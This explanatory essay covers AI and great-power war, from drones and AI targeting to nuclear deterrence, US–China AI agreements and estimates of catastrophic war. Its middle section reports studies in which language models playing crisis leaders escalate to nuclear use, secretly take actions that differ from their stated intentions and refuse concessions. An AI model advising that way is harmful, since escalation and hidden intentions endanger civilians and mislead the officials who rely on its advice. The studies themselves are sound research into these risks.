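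Cheaper weapons are already in use. Ukraine says it built about 2.2 million drones in 2024, up from a few thousand in 2022. Most are small remote-controlled aircraft that cost around $500 and carry a kilogram or two of explosive. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, attributed 60–70% of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment to small drones.

The usual defence against drones is to jam their radio link, but AI can let a drone steer itself over the last stretch to its target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. If a drone costs $500, the cost per hit would fall from $2,500–$5,000 to about $700, plus the price of the guidance.

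Ukraine's drone output grew several hundredfold between 2022 and 2024, but the war's yearly death toll changed little. Some drones replaced artillery shells that were in short supply. Soldiers also spread out and hid, as earlier armies did in response to the deadlier weapons that Dupuy studied.

Small drones would matter less in a war between China and the United States. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, too far for most of them to fly, and drones that can cross it cost far more. In 2023, the Pentagon set out to field thousands of drones by August 2025, mainly to counter China, but according to press reports it had received hundreds by then.

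AI has also sped up the search for targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said that one system produced 100 targets a day in Gaza in 2021, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. In 2024, the magazine +972 reported that another Israeli program, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent only about twenty seconds on each name. The army denied using Lavender to pick targets and called it a database for cross-checking intelligence. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that about 20 American soldiers using the Maven software could match a targeting staff of some 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003.

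Precision weapons can therefore still cause heavy casualties if software makes the list of targets much longer. Against another great power, though, the best missiles would run out before the targets did, as in the CSIS games. AI might add most to the death toll by helping factories replace those missiles quickly, which would prolong a war that would otherwise have stalled. Faster production would require new plants for rocket motors and explosives as well as better software.

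### How fast do general technologies change armies?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks general technologies raise national power slowly. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread new methods widely through their economies, which took decades, and not always those that invented them. In American factories, electric motors supplied only about half of mechanical power by 1920, nearly forty years after the first central power stations opened. Owners had to redesign whole buildings around the motors before they gained much.

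Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), with electricity as their main case. Electricity eventually changed almost everything an army did, from communications to production, but only after long delays and mostly in countries with a strong civilian electrical industry. If AI follows this pattern, a country that leads in AI research will not quickly gain a military advantage, and its rivals will have time to respond.

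Drones are a partial counterexample, since two armies at war rebuilt their tactics around them in about three years. Copying software is also much cheaper than rewiring a factory, and AI that can do engineering work could shorten the delays Ding describes. A country can also build a single weapon without first changing its whole economy. The atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. Ding's argument is therefore more convincing about overall military strength than about one decisive use of AI, such as breaking into an enemy's command network.

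### Decisions at machine speed

If one side's weapons react in seconds, the other side has to automate too or lose. Two automated forces could then turn a small clash into a large one before anyone in either government understood what was happening. The writer Paul Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by about 9% and back up, mostly within half an hour. Exchanges have since tightened the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no similar authority can halt fighting between two hostile armies.

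Automation can also give leaders more time. A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and officers spend some of that time working out whether a warning of attack is real. Software that did this in one minute instead of five would give leaders four more minutes to decide.

People might trust an AI warning system too much. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack is one in 10,000 a year, and a warning system catches every attack but also gives one false alarm every ten years. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, about 99% of alarms would still be false. An officer who had learned to rely on the better system might be slower to doubt it than Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. Engineers also have no real nuclear attacks to train such a system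 on, only exercises and simulations.

No government is known to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Even the Soviet Perimeter system of the 1980s, often called the Dead Hand, reportedly left the final step to a few officers in a bunker, who were meant to receive authority if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of launch decisions. These promises don't cover the analysts and advisers further down, who may use AI to summarise intelligence or draft options. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had agreed to let the American military use its language model, Grok, in classified systems (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated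 war scenarios*).

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would act or advise in a crisis. In one of the first well-known experiments, in 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of invented countries. All five escalated, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. A 2025 follow-up found much the same in twelve newer models. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

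*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed game since then. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

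In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and in 16, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. After one side used a nuclear weapon, the other backed down only 18% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

In war games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time, but with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them.

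The rules explain some of this. Every game had to have a winner, some scenarios included a warning that a model's opportunity might never return, and the only consequence of nuclear war for a model was a lower score. Payne also added random accidents that could replace a model's chosen action, always with a more aggressive one. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the games.

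Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked AI models single questions instead of having them play a long game. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and to make threats in 8–22%, depending on the model.

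The two results conflict less than they seem to. Each of Payne's games had about 31 decisions across both sides. A 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to at least one use in 47% of games. The number of decisions could therefore explain roughly half of the 95%, and the rules of the game may explain much of the rest.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of a question only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

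The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models, each advising a country, decide whether to launch one against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. When a strike was pointless because the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with the question in English and in none with it in Japanese. Keeping the question in English but adding an instruction to write its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to write it in Japanese gave 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. The prompt included an instruction to win and no mention of civilians, so these rates don't show what a model would advise a real government.

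In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that such games provide data about language models, not about the people who would run a nuclear crisis. They find the escalation unsurprising because models learn from published strategy, which discusses threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat, and from official statements, which exaggerate how willing governments are to use nuclear weapons.

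The games can't predict what a president would do, but they show how models behave, which an army needs to know before it lets one draft its options. The models' inconsistency may be a bigger problem than their aggression, because a staff that asks only once won't know that a second answer might have been the opposite. None of these experiments measured how much a model's advice changes human decisions, which matters most for the risk of war. They also tested models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

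Automation might strengthen deterrence. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats seemed more credible when backed by an automated system. James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen made a similar point to reporters, according to TechSpot. A threat is more believable if nobody can call it off, but that also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

### Could better sensors expose nuclear forces?

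A secure second strike depends mainly on weapons that an attacker can't find. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from satellites, drones and underwater microphones, and by searching more images than human analysts could. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles had already made nuclear forces easier to destroy. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 report from the Australian National University, concluded that submarines would likely become detectable in most circumstances by the 2050s.

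Submarines are hard to find at sea. Radio waves and light fade quickly in water, so submarine hunters depend mostly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. Suppose a submarine can hide anywhere in 20 million square kilometres of ocean, and one sensor can hear it from 10 kilometres away. Each sensor then covers about 314 square kilometres, so watching the whole area takes about 64,000 sensors. If the submarine's builders make it quiet enough to halve the detection distance, the number rises fourfold, to about 255,000. Software that picks out weaker sounds reduces the number, so the result depends on whether detection improves faster than submarines get quieter.

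Hiding on land is harder, but a country can conceal its mobile missiles with tunnels, sheds and decoys. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches, because the hider can feed false signals to the enemy's software.

An attacker would also have to find nearly everything at once. If ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is 35%. Even at 99% each, the chance of destroying all ten is only 90%, and one surviving American submarine can carry about 90 warheads. These calculations assume that the chance of destroying one submarine is independent of the others. A breakthrough that exposed one might expose them all, which would make a successful first strike more likely.

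In June 2025, Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers parked in the open, using 117 drones that its agents had hidden in lorries and driven close to air bases deep inside Russia. The raid showed how cheaply a state can now reach part of a nuclear arsenal, but parked bombers were always the easiest part to destroy.

Deterrence could weaken even if submarines stay hidden, because governments may fear that their submarines can be found. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike may keep them ready to launch on warning, build many more, or let junior commanders fire them. China has more reason to worry than the United States because its missile submarines are fewer and noisier.

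### Striking before a rival pulls ahead

A government that expects AI to make its rival much stronger faces a severe commitment problem, because the shift in power could come within a few years and be hard to reverse. The threat of nuclear retaliation normally makes an early attack far too dangerous. But if leaders thought the rival's AI could soon find their submarines or disable their missiles, they would also expect to lose their own nuclear deterrent by waiting.

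*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes a way to turn this fear into a source of stability. It has four main steps.

1. The first state to build AI far beyond human ability might gain the power to disarm every rival, or might lose control of the system.
2. Either outcome would threaten other states' survival, so they would have good reason to stop the project.
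3. They could do so, because advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage.
4. Each state therefore expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance and refrains from making one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the world. Sabotage could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, then move to attacks on power supplies and, as a last resort, the bombing of data centres. To keep sabotage from starting a war, they want states to agree on which responses would follow which acts, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

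Critics doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project would work like nuclear deterrence. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, and it may not be able to see the project's progress. Jason Ross Arnold called this an "observability problem" in 2025. Satellites can spot a new data centre but not a better algorithm, so a government could strike too late or strike a harmless project. Peter Wildeford argued the same year that states could spread out and protect their computers, and that sabotage might only delay their projects. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned that the scheme could make preventive attacks more likely.

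Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that nuclear deterrence has also always worked with uncertain intelligence and unclear red lines, and that nobody has offered a better option. But Iran's nuclear programme is a discouraging precedent. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and at most delayed the programme. Air strikes followed in 2025, and a much larger war in 2026. Unlike Iran, China and the United States could respond with nuclear weapons, which might make either country harder to attack, or make an attack far more dangerous.

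In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb, and sounded out Moscow about joint action. President Johnson decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb in October 1964. His decision looks wise now partly because the bomb did not let China dominate its rivals. If Ding is right that general technologies spread slowly, a country's lead in AI may matter less than its rivals fear, and the greater danger is that national leaders overestimate its importance.

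### How AI could lower the risk

AI might help governments check whether others are keeping their arms-control promises. The United States and Russia no longer inspect each other's nuclear forces or exchange data on them. Software that compares satellite images could detect new silos or unusual movements sooner than a small team of analysts. But the images don't show how many warheads are inside a missile, so the software would replace only part of what inspectors did. Checking an agreement on AI would be harder still. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they may find it hard to tell a dangerous program from a harmless one.

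Better forecasts could also prevent some wars that begin because each side overrates its own chances. This would work only if both governments trusted similar forecasts, and each would still have reasons to keep secrets and bluff. Panda and Reddie see more promise in using language models to prepare war games for human players, for example by writing scenarios and suggesting how an enemy might respond.

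The eight AI models that Jensen and colleagues tested gave mixed advice on arms control. Two of them recommended against cooperation about 70% of the time. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 cases, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the apparent hostility therefore came from limiting the models to two answers.

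### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2026, China and the United States began to treat AI as a crisis-management issue. During a state visit to Washington in September, Xi Jinping urged President Trump to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted limits (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)). At APEC in Shenzhen in November, Trump again rejected global regulation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The table compares an earlier promise by Xi and President Biden with what Xi and Trump agreed.

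| Date | Agreement | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in both governments' accounts |
| September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents | Yes |
| September 2026 | The two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" | Only the promise to sign one |
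| November 2026 | Humans take part in all military decisions that use AI | No |

The September entries come from the official list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in them, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from growing. An incident channel could help if, for example, one country's AI system broke into the other's networks without orders. Like the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis, it would work only if someone answered quickly and the other side believed the explanation.

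The November agreement is known mainly from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on television after returning from Shenzhen (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Using the administration's term "SI" for superintelligence, he said that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

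Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in charge of military AI is broader than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but much vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work. An officer who approves a machine's target after twenty seconds is "involved" in the decision. A promise about "major" military actions could also exclude small clashes that might grow into a larger war. Neither country can check whether a person or a program gave the other's orders.

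## How likely is a great-power war, and how likely is a catastrophic one?

Most estimates of the chance of a great-power war by 2050 fall between a fifth and a third. Estimates of the chance that a war this century kills everyone range from about 1% to practically zero, because they depend on how researchers extrapolate from past wars to far deadlier ones.

Forecasters usually start with the rate of past wars, lower it in case war has become less likely, and then use the sizes of past wars to judge how bad the next one could be. The researcher Stephen Clare has done this most explicitly. Vasco Grilo's critique, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, quotes Clare's three main estimates for the rest of this century: about 45% for a direct great-power conflict, on the order of 10% for a war at least as bad as the Second World War, and about 1% for a war that causes human extinction.

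### Where the 45% comes from

Clare considered whether the annual risk of a major great-power war is still 2%, as it was over the past five centuries, or fell by 80% after 1945, to 0.4%. Before accounting for the absence of such a war since 1945, he gave a 65% probability to an unchanged risk, mainly because states still compete without a world government, and 35% to a lower one.

1. An unchanged risk gives a 21% chance of 77 quiet years, from 1945 to 2022. The lower risk gives 73%.
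2. Multiplying by the starting beliefs gives 0.65 × 0.21 = 0.14 for an unchanged risk and 0.35 × 0.73 = 0.26 for a lower one. The lower risk now has 65% of the total, so the quiet years have reversed the starting odds.
3. Over the next 77 years, the chance of at least one war is 79% if the risk is unchanged and 27% if it is lower.
4. The weighted average is 0.35 × 79% + 0.65 × 27% = 45%.

The table shows how the answer changes if one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

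| Assumption | Chance of war by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Clare's own assumptions | 45% |
| 80% starting belief in an unchanged risk | 55% |
| 40% starting belief in an unchanged risk | 35% |
| 1.5 major wars per century in the past instead of 2 | 41% |
| Risk fell by 50% after 1945 instead of 80% | 65% |
| Risk fell by 95% after 1945 | 29% |

The size of the assumed fall in risk affects the estimate most, and Clare chose it by judgement. The past rate of great-power war affects the estimate less than one might expect, because a higher rate also makes the years without a great-power war stronger evidence that the risk has fallen.

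It is also unclear which wars the 45% covers, but the figure is closer to the chance of a world war than to the chance of any direct conflict between great powers, which should be higher. The rate of two a century comes from what Levy called general wars. According to 80,000 Hours, these involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and kill more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. A naval war over Taiwan between only China and the United States would not qualify.

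Clare's later 80,000 Hours profile gives about a 30% chance of a great-power war before 2050, up from about 22% in his earlier model. In the profile, a war counts if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and has at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. This looser definition explains some of the increase, and the rest reflects his judgement of present dangers, such as the dispute over Taiwan and competition in AI.

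### What forecasters expect

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast world events. In November 2026, some 3,300 forecasters on its question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* put the chance at 22%. They disagree widely. In 2025, when the figure was also 22%, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 14.5% to 35%.

The question *When will "World War Three" start?* on Manifold, another forecasting site, reproduces the full definition. The war must kill at least 10 million people and involve countries with at least 30% of world output or half of world population. A country counts only if it suffers or directly causes at least 1,000 deaths, so sending weapons is not enough.

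Another question, Metaculus' *Will a world war begin before 2151?*, covers a much longer period. TomL's *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021) and Stevens's *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021) are each about war between two particular countries. The table compares the forecasts that 80,000 Hours collected in 2023 with later ones.

| War | What must happen | 2023 | Later |
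|---|---|---|---|
| World War III before 2050 | 10 million deaths; countries with 30% of world output or half of world population | 20% | 22% (November 2026) |
| World war before 2151 | Over 0.5% of humanity killed and over half of all countries at war, or over 1% killed and over a tenth at war (with further conditions on population) | 52% | 60% (January 2025) |
| US–China war before 2035 | 1,000 battle deaths in a calendar year | 17% | 15% (November 2025) |
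| US–Russia war before 2050 | 1,000 battle deaths | 20% | 10% (October 2025) |

These forecasts are not very consistent with each other. In late 2025, forecasters put the chance of a US–China war at 15% both before 2035 and before 2050, which would mean the extra fifteen years add no risk, though only 60 people had answered the question about 2050. The chances of a US–China war and a US–Russia war before 2050 add up to at most 25%. Unless forecasters think a third world war is likely to start some other way, a 22% chance of one implies that nearly all of these wars would kill 10 million people. That is hard to reconcile with the 80,000 Hours view that the next great-power war would probably cause fewer than a million casualties.

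The probability is much higher for a lower threshold of violence. In 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 49% chance that armed conflict between the United States and China would kill at least 100 people before 2050. Together with the 15% above, this implies that about three in ten such clashes would become wars.

If a forecasting question defines "great power" poorly, it can be settled as if a great-power war had begun when none has. Barnett (2020), in *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, asked when two of the world's ten largest military spenders would next be at war. In March 2023, the median forecast was 2048. Metaculus settled the question in April 2024 as if the war had already begun, presumably because of the war in Ukraine. Russia was among the top three spenders in 2023, and Ukraine had risen to eighth, according to SIPRI figures in the Odessa Journal. Metaculus also cancelled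 a linked question, ForkLeaf's *Will the next "Great Power" war be a nuclear war?*. A replacement for Barnett's question defines great powers by output, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Its median is 2045, but it had only 19 forecasters.

### What experts expect

Expert surveys sound more alarming, partly because they often don't measure probability. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, surveyed 447 strategists and forecasting practitioners from 72 countries for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. More than 40% expected a world war within ten years, with great powers fighting on several fronts. Of those who expected one, 43% thought it would most likely start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. Among all respondents, 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50% two years earlier.

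A finding that 40% of experts expect a world war does not mean that experts, on average, think its chance is 40%. If those 40% each think a war 60% likely and the others each think it 10% likely, the average probability is 30%. If everyone thought it 45% likely, nobody would "expect" a war, although the average would be higher. The sample is also far from representative of the world's experts, since about half were American, roughly three-quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50.

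*Middle East Conflict, Russia-Ukraine War, and U.S.-Venezuela Tensions* summarises the Council on Foreign Relations' yearly survey of over 600 American foreign policy experts. The experts gave a crisis between China and Taiwan at least an even chance of occurring in 2026. But a crisis need not involve fighting, and they gave at least even odds to 28 of the survey's 30 scenarios.

In an older survey of 50 experts by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century, the median probabilities over twenty years were 20% for a war between NATO and Russia, 10% for one between the United States and China, and 5% for a nuclear conflict that kills more than 80 million people. Clare gives these numbers little weight because the survey did not name the experts, define the wars precisely or report how much the answers varied.

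### Can anyone check these forecasts?

Clare trusts Metaculus somewhat more than the survey because its forecasters have a public record, and there is some evidence that events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. But most of that record must come from questions with short deadlines. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, and researchers know little about how accurate forecasts are over several decades.

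Even when the outcome of a forecasting question is known, it provides little information about how likely a rare event was. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 2.5% chance of active warfare between the United States and China before 2027. With less than a month to go, that forecast looks good, but so would a forecast of 0.1% or 10%. Distinguishing a 1% risk per century from a 0.1% risk would require hundreds of centuries of observation.

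Forecasters also choose which questions to answer, so those who answer questions about world wars may be unusually worried about such wars. Rewards for accuracy work poorly here because a forecaster who correctly predicts the end of civilisation can't be rewarded afterwards.

Small groups can give especially strange answers. On Metaculus' *How much will world population decline after World War 3* (2021), 26 people predicted that if such a war happens by 2050, the world would lose a median of 4.65% of its population, or nearly 400 million people today. They also gave a one-in-four chance of losing more than 38.5%. Combined with a 22% chance of the war, that would mean a 5.5% chance of losing over three billion people, which is far more pessimistic than Clare's estimates.

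### How likely is another war as bad as the Second World War?

For the largest wars, Clare used a different model, which assumes that one interstate war of any kind starts every two years, or about 38 by 2100, and that their sizes follow the power law in Braumoeller's *Only the Dead*. Under that power law, about one war in 200 causes 30 million battle deaths, nearly twice as many as the Second World War. The chance of at least one such war by 2100 is about 18% if nothing has changed, or about 8% allowing for a decline in war. Clare's figure of roughly 10% is for a war at least as bad as the Second World War.

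The estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of war sizes. Clauset expects a war as large as the Second World War every 161 years on average. If we combine that rate with Clare's 65% credence that the world has become safer, and assume 80% fewer wars if it has, the chance of a war that large by 2100 is about 19%, nearly twice Clare's figure.

A bigger problem is that the model leaves out who is fighting. It gives a border war between Belize and Guatemala the same chance of growing into a world war as one between China and India. Clare acknowledges this and worries far more about a war between China and India. The model overstates the danger if nuclear deterrence stops great powers from escalating, but understates it if their wars grow more easily because they have more soldiers, money and allies.

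Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety answered Clare's questions. They gave a 23.5% chance of a great-power war this century, about half his figure, but a 25% chance of a war as bad as the Second World War. They rated the second more likely partly because they were unsure whether it had to be between great powers. They put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, a tenth of Clare's estimate.

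### Could a war kill everyone?

Braumoeller's curve implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing 8 billion battle deaths, roughly the world's population. Clauset's formula for interstate wars gives a similar chance, about 1 in 3,000, but this is weak confirmation because both extend a power law from much the same data. Moving Clauset's exponent to either end of its margin of error changes the estimate to about 1 in 1,100 or 1 in 8,000.

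With 50 wars in a century, Braumoeller's figure implies a 1.5% chance of extinction. Clare doubled the chance per war to allow for civilian deaths, which gives 2.3% by 2100 if nothing has changed. He then assumed that a safer world would have a fifth as many wars, each half as likely to escalate to extinction, which gives 0.23%. The weighted average of the two estimates is just under 1%.

There are two reasons to think the 1 in 3,300 estimate is too low. First, battle deaths exclude civilians, so a war could kill everyone with far fewer than 8 billion battle deaths. The Second World War caused about four deaths in total for every battle death, and at that ratio 2 billion battle deaths would be enough. Under the power law, a war that size is about twice as likely as one with 8 billion battle deaths, so Clare's doubling seems reasonable. Second, the data go back to 1816, and wars fought with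 cannon and horses are weak evidence of what nuclear or biological weapons could do.

The main reason to think the figure is too high is that nothing in the data shows that the curve continues to 8 billion battle deaths, about 480 times the Second World War's toll. Armies would struggle to keep fighting as their countries collapsed, and almost every leader would want to stop before everyone was dead. Clare himself finds it hard to imagine how the Second World War could have gone on to kill every Australian farmer. Even the severe nuclear winter estimates leave billions of survivors.

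80,000 Hours also adds up the risks from particular weapons. It estimates a 0.01% chance that nuclear weapons cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects, in the next hundred years. It attributes half of that, 0.005%, to major wars, and assumes the same 0.005% each for biological weapons, AI, unknown future weapons and conventional war. The total is 0.025%, or one in 4,000, but all five figures are guesses.

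This low estimate and the power law together give the profile's range of 0.025–1% for the chance of an extinction-level war this century. Clare doubles the range to 0.05–2% to include wars that could do lasting damage without killing everyone, for example by letting a dictatorship entrench itself worldwide. The estimate leaves out indirect effects, such as governments becoming careless with dangerous technology because of a war.

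### Are the extinction figures inflated?

Grilo thinks Clare's 1% is far too high. He took the share of humanity that died as soldiers in each year from 1816 to 2014, kept the worst tenth of years, and fitted 111 kinds of curve to them. One of these, a power law, gave a 0.0122% yearly chance of extinction, almost exactly the 0.0124% that Clare's estimate implies. But most of the other curves fall much faster beyond the worst years on record, and the median estimate from the hundred best-fitting curves was about one in 16 trillion a year. Grilo repeated the exercise with data for 1400–2000 in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024).

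A close fit to the data cannot show which curve is right. More than a hundred curves matched the data almost perfectly by Grilo's measure, yet the yearly chance of extinction they implied ranged from zero to 15.7%. At the highest rate, humanity would be very unlikely to have survived for two centuries. Clauset told Grilo that this measure is a poor test for heavy-tailed data, and that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". Theory might help choose between the curves, but Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that researchers had studied how wars start and largely neglected how they grow.

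In the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Clare conceded that his estimate was too high because he had relied too heavily on one curve. He still thought Grilo's estimate was far too low for a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads and improving biotechnology. Grilo replied that more destructive weapons don't necessarily cause more deaths, since defences also improve, and that the area a nuclear first strike could destroy has shrunk by 89% since 1962. He described his estimate as a starting point that didn't yet consider particular weapons, and accepted that it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

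Much of the gap between them comes from how they combine the curves. The median stays near zero when most curves put the risk near zero, even if a few put it much higher. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that Clare's 1% is right and a nine-in-ten chance that the risk is zero. The median is zero, but the average, and so the overall risk, is 0.1%. Grilo objects that a single bad model can dominate an average. In his data, adding one curve to 33 others raised the average yearly risk from practically nothing to about six in a million.

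An average is still the right method if each curve's weight reflects how plausible it is. Grilo's median counts the curves equally, although a curve's presence in a software package is no evidence that wars follow it. An estimate anywhere near one in 16 trillion would require being almost certain that the power law stops holding before deaths reach the whole population and that no new weapon could do what past wars did not. Neither the data nor current theory justifies that much confidence. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction risks, ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the uncertainty as deep, since any cause of extinction would have to be either historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented.
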